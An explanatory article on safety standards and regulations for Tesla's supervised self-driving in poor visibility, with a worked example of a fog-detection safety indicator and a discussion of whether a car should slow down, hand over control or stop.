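ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. A camera facing a low sun may work as designed and still leave the car unable to detect a pedestrian. The standard calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that exposes it, such as low sun, a triggering condition. Engineers have to search for triggering conditions, test the system under the known ones, and argue that the risk from undiscovered ones is acceptably low. They also have to watch for new ones after release. The standard sets no maximum miss rate, so each manufacturer chooses and defends its own.

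ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies similar reasoning to machine learning. It covers safety requirements for the model, the quality and coverage of its training data, testing, and measures during operation, which can include run-time monitoring. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement among its members than a full standard.

UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it doesn't directly cover supervised FSD. It requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. A claim such as "the car slows down in fog before its detector becomes unreliable" would need supporting test results and a way to notice if it stops being true.

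UN rules are binding in countries that apply them, and manufacturers there need approval before selling a car. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the driver may look away from the road until the car signals the driver to take over. The car has to detect when it is reaching its limits, and the manufacturer needs a strategy, such as slowing down or handing back control, for weather that reduces sensor range.

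Regulation 171 covers assistance systems that the driver must constantly supervise. It requires the system to keep the driver engaged and the manufacturer to monitor and report safety-relevant events after release. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Netherlands approved FSD Supervised under this regulation in April 2026. The Dutch regulator sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot check what evidence it accepted on poor visibility. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, based on a safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management, and reporting from the road.

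These documents leave the choice of monitor and threshold to the manufacturer and ask for a justification. None of them gives a formula for turning a test result into an alarm, so their value depends heavily on whether someone independent examines the justification.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a limit, tied to one claim in the safety case. When the measurement crosses the limit, the claim is no longer supported, even if there has been no crash. SPIs give engineers much more data than crashes do, because an assumption can fail hundreds of times before a failure hurts someone.

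For example, a manufacturer might assume that in fog with 50 to 100 metres of visibility, the car detects a vehicle ahead too late for normal braking and fails to warn the driver in at most 2% of encounters. Once the car detects a vehicle, the software can check the stored frames to see whether the car had reported it, or warned the driver, at the required distance.

Suppose the fleet records 600 of these encounters over a winter, all on separate drives. At a rate of 2%, about 12 late detections would be normal. The engineers set the limit at 19, since chance alone would produce 19 or more less than 4% of the time. If the true rate is 4%, the count will reach the limit with a probability of about 88%. (These probabilities hold for a single check at the end of the winter. Engineers who look every week need a sequential test, such as the betting method.)

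The fleet records 24. That is 4% of encounters, with a lower 95% bound of about 2.8%, so the assumption of 2% is wrong.

The quickest response is to lower the car's maximum speed in such fog. If the lower speed would have made 15 of the 24 late detections early enough, nine remain, or 1.5%. The upper 95% bound is about 2.6%, though, so the manufacturer can't yet claim 2% again. If it can't accept the uncertainty, it has to switch the system off in that kind of fog until it has more data.

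Meanwhile, engineers examine the 24 cases for a common cause. Perhaps most involve grey lorries without lights, which the test images lacked. The engineers collect and label more examples, retrain the detector, and test it together with its monitor. After the update, the count restarts from zero.

This count omits vehicles that the car never detects. If there were another 24, the true rate would be 48 in 624, or 7.7%. The count can therefore refute the assumption of 2% but cannot confirm it. Sudden braking by the driver, a radar return or a crash report can reveal some of the missing cases.

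Other assumptions, such as the share of driving in fog, need their own indicators. A manufacturer could also track warning time by recording what share of its visibility alerts came at least ten seconds before the driver had to act. NHTSA now wants to reconstruct similar information for the nine crashes.

All of this depends on the records. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes crashes may have gone unreported as a result. A manufacturer with that problem could not calculate the fog indicator either, which also depends on the cars recognising fog reliably.

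### Slowing down, handing over or stopping

An alarm is only useful if the car or driver can do something safer than carrying on. Slowing down is the mildest response. It shortens the distance at which the detector has to find an obstacle, does not depend on the driver, and causes little disruption if the alarm was false, so a car can slow down at a lower alarm threshold than it would need to hand over control or stop.

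Under UN Regulation 157, a car that asks its driver to take over generally has to wait at least ten seconds for a response before it begins an emergency stop, although a severe fault allows it to begin immediately. At 130 km/h, it covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds while relying on the perception system it has just flagged as unreliable. A handover therefore needs an alarm that warns before perception fails. A monitor that detects a missed vehicle only after the miss can still trigger braking, but it leaves too little time for an orderly handover.

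FSD drivers are already supposed to be watching the road, so a handover should be quicker. But according to NHTSA, the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that drivers may not have known that visibility was too poor for the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency also asked Tesla about 15 public statements, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes that could easily mistake a silent yellow message for a minor notice.

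Stopping protects a car from hazards ahead but makes it an obstacle for the traffic behind. Suppose a human driver follows at 100 km/h in fog and can see 60 metres. With a one-second reaction time and firm braking at 7 m/s², the driver needs 83 metres to stop. If the car ahead has stopped, the driver hits it at about 64 km/h. If it has only slowed to 60 km/h, the driver can avoid a crash by matching its speed, which requires a gap of about 20 metres.

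The deaths of two Tesla drivers in October 2025 show the danger of standing still in traffic. In Florida, a lorry struck a Model 3 that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway at night and pushed it into a second lorry. In Arizona, a pickup truck hit another Model 3 from behind on a motorway shortly after three in the morning. Popa describes Tesla's reports to NHTSA, which list both cars at a speed of zero with a driver assistance system verified to be engaged. Lambert (2026) reported the Arizona case in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*.

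Neither crash is known to involve a visibility alarm. Tesla redacted the accounts of what happened, so the public cannot tell whether the software stopped the car, the driver did, or something else went wrong. The crashes are therefore evidence only about the danger of a stopped car.

A hard shoulder or an exit is a safer place to stop than a live lane, but the car may have to change lanes with an impaired view to reach it. If the side and rear cameras still work, the car can slow down, switch on its hazard lights and move over. If dust has blocked those cameras too, changing lanes may be more dangerous than stopping in the current one. The car therefore has to detect which sensors have failed before it changes lanes or stops, and a single "poor visibility" alarm does not identify them.
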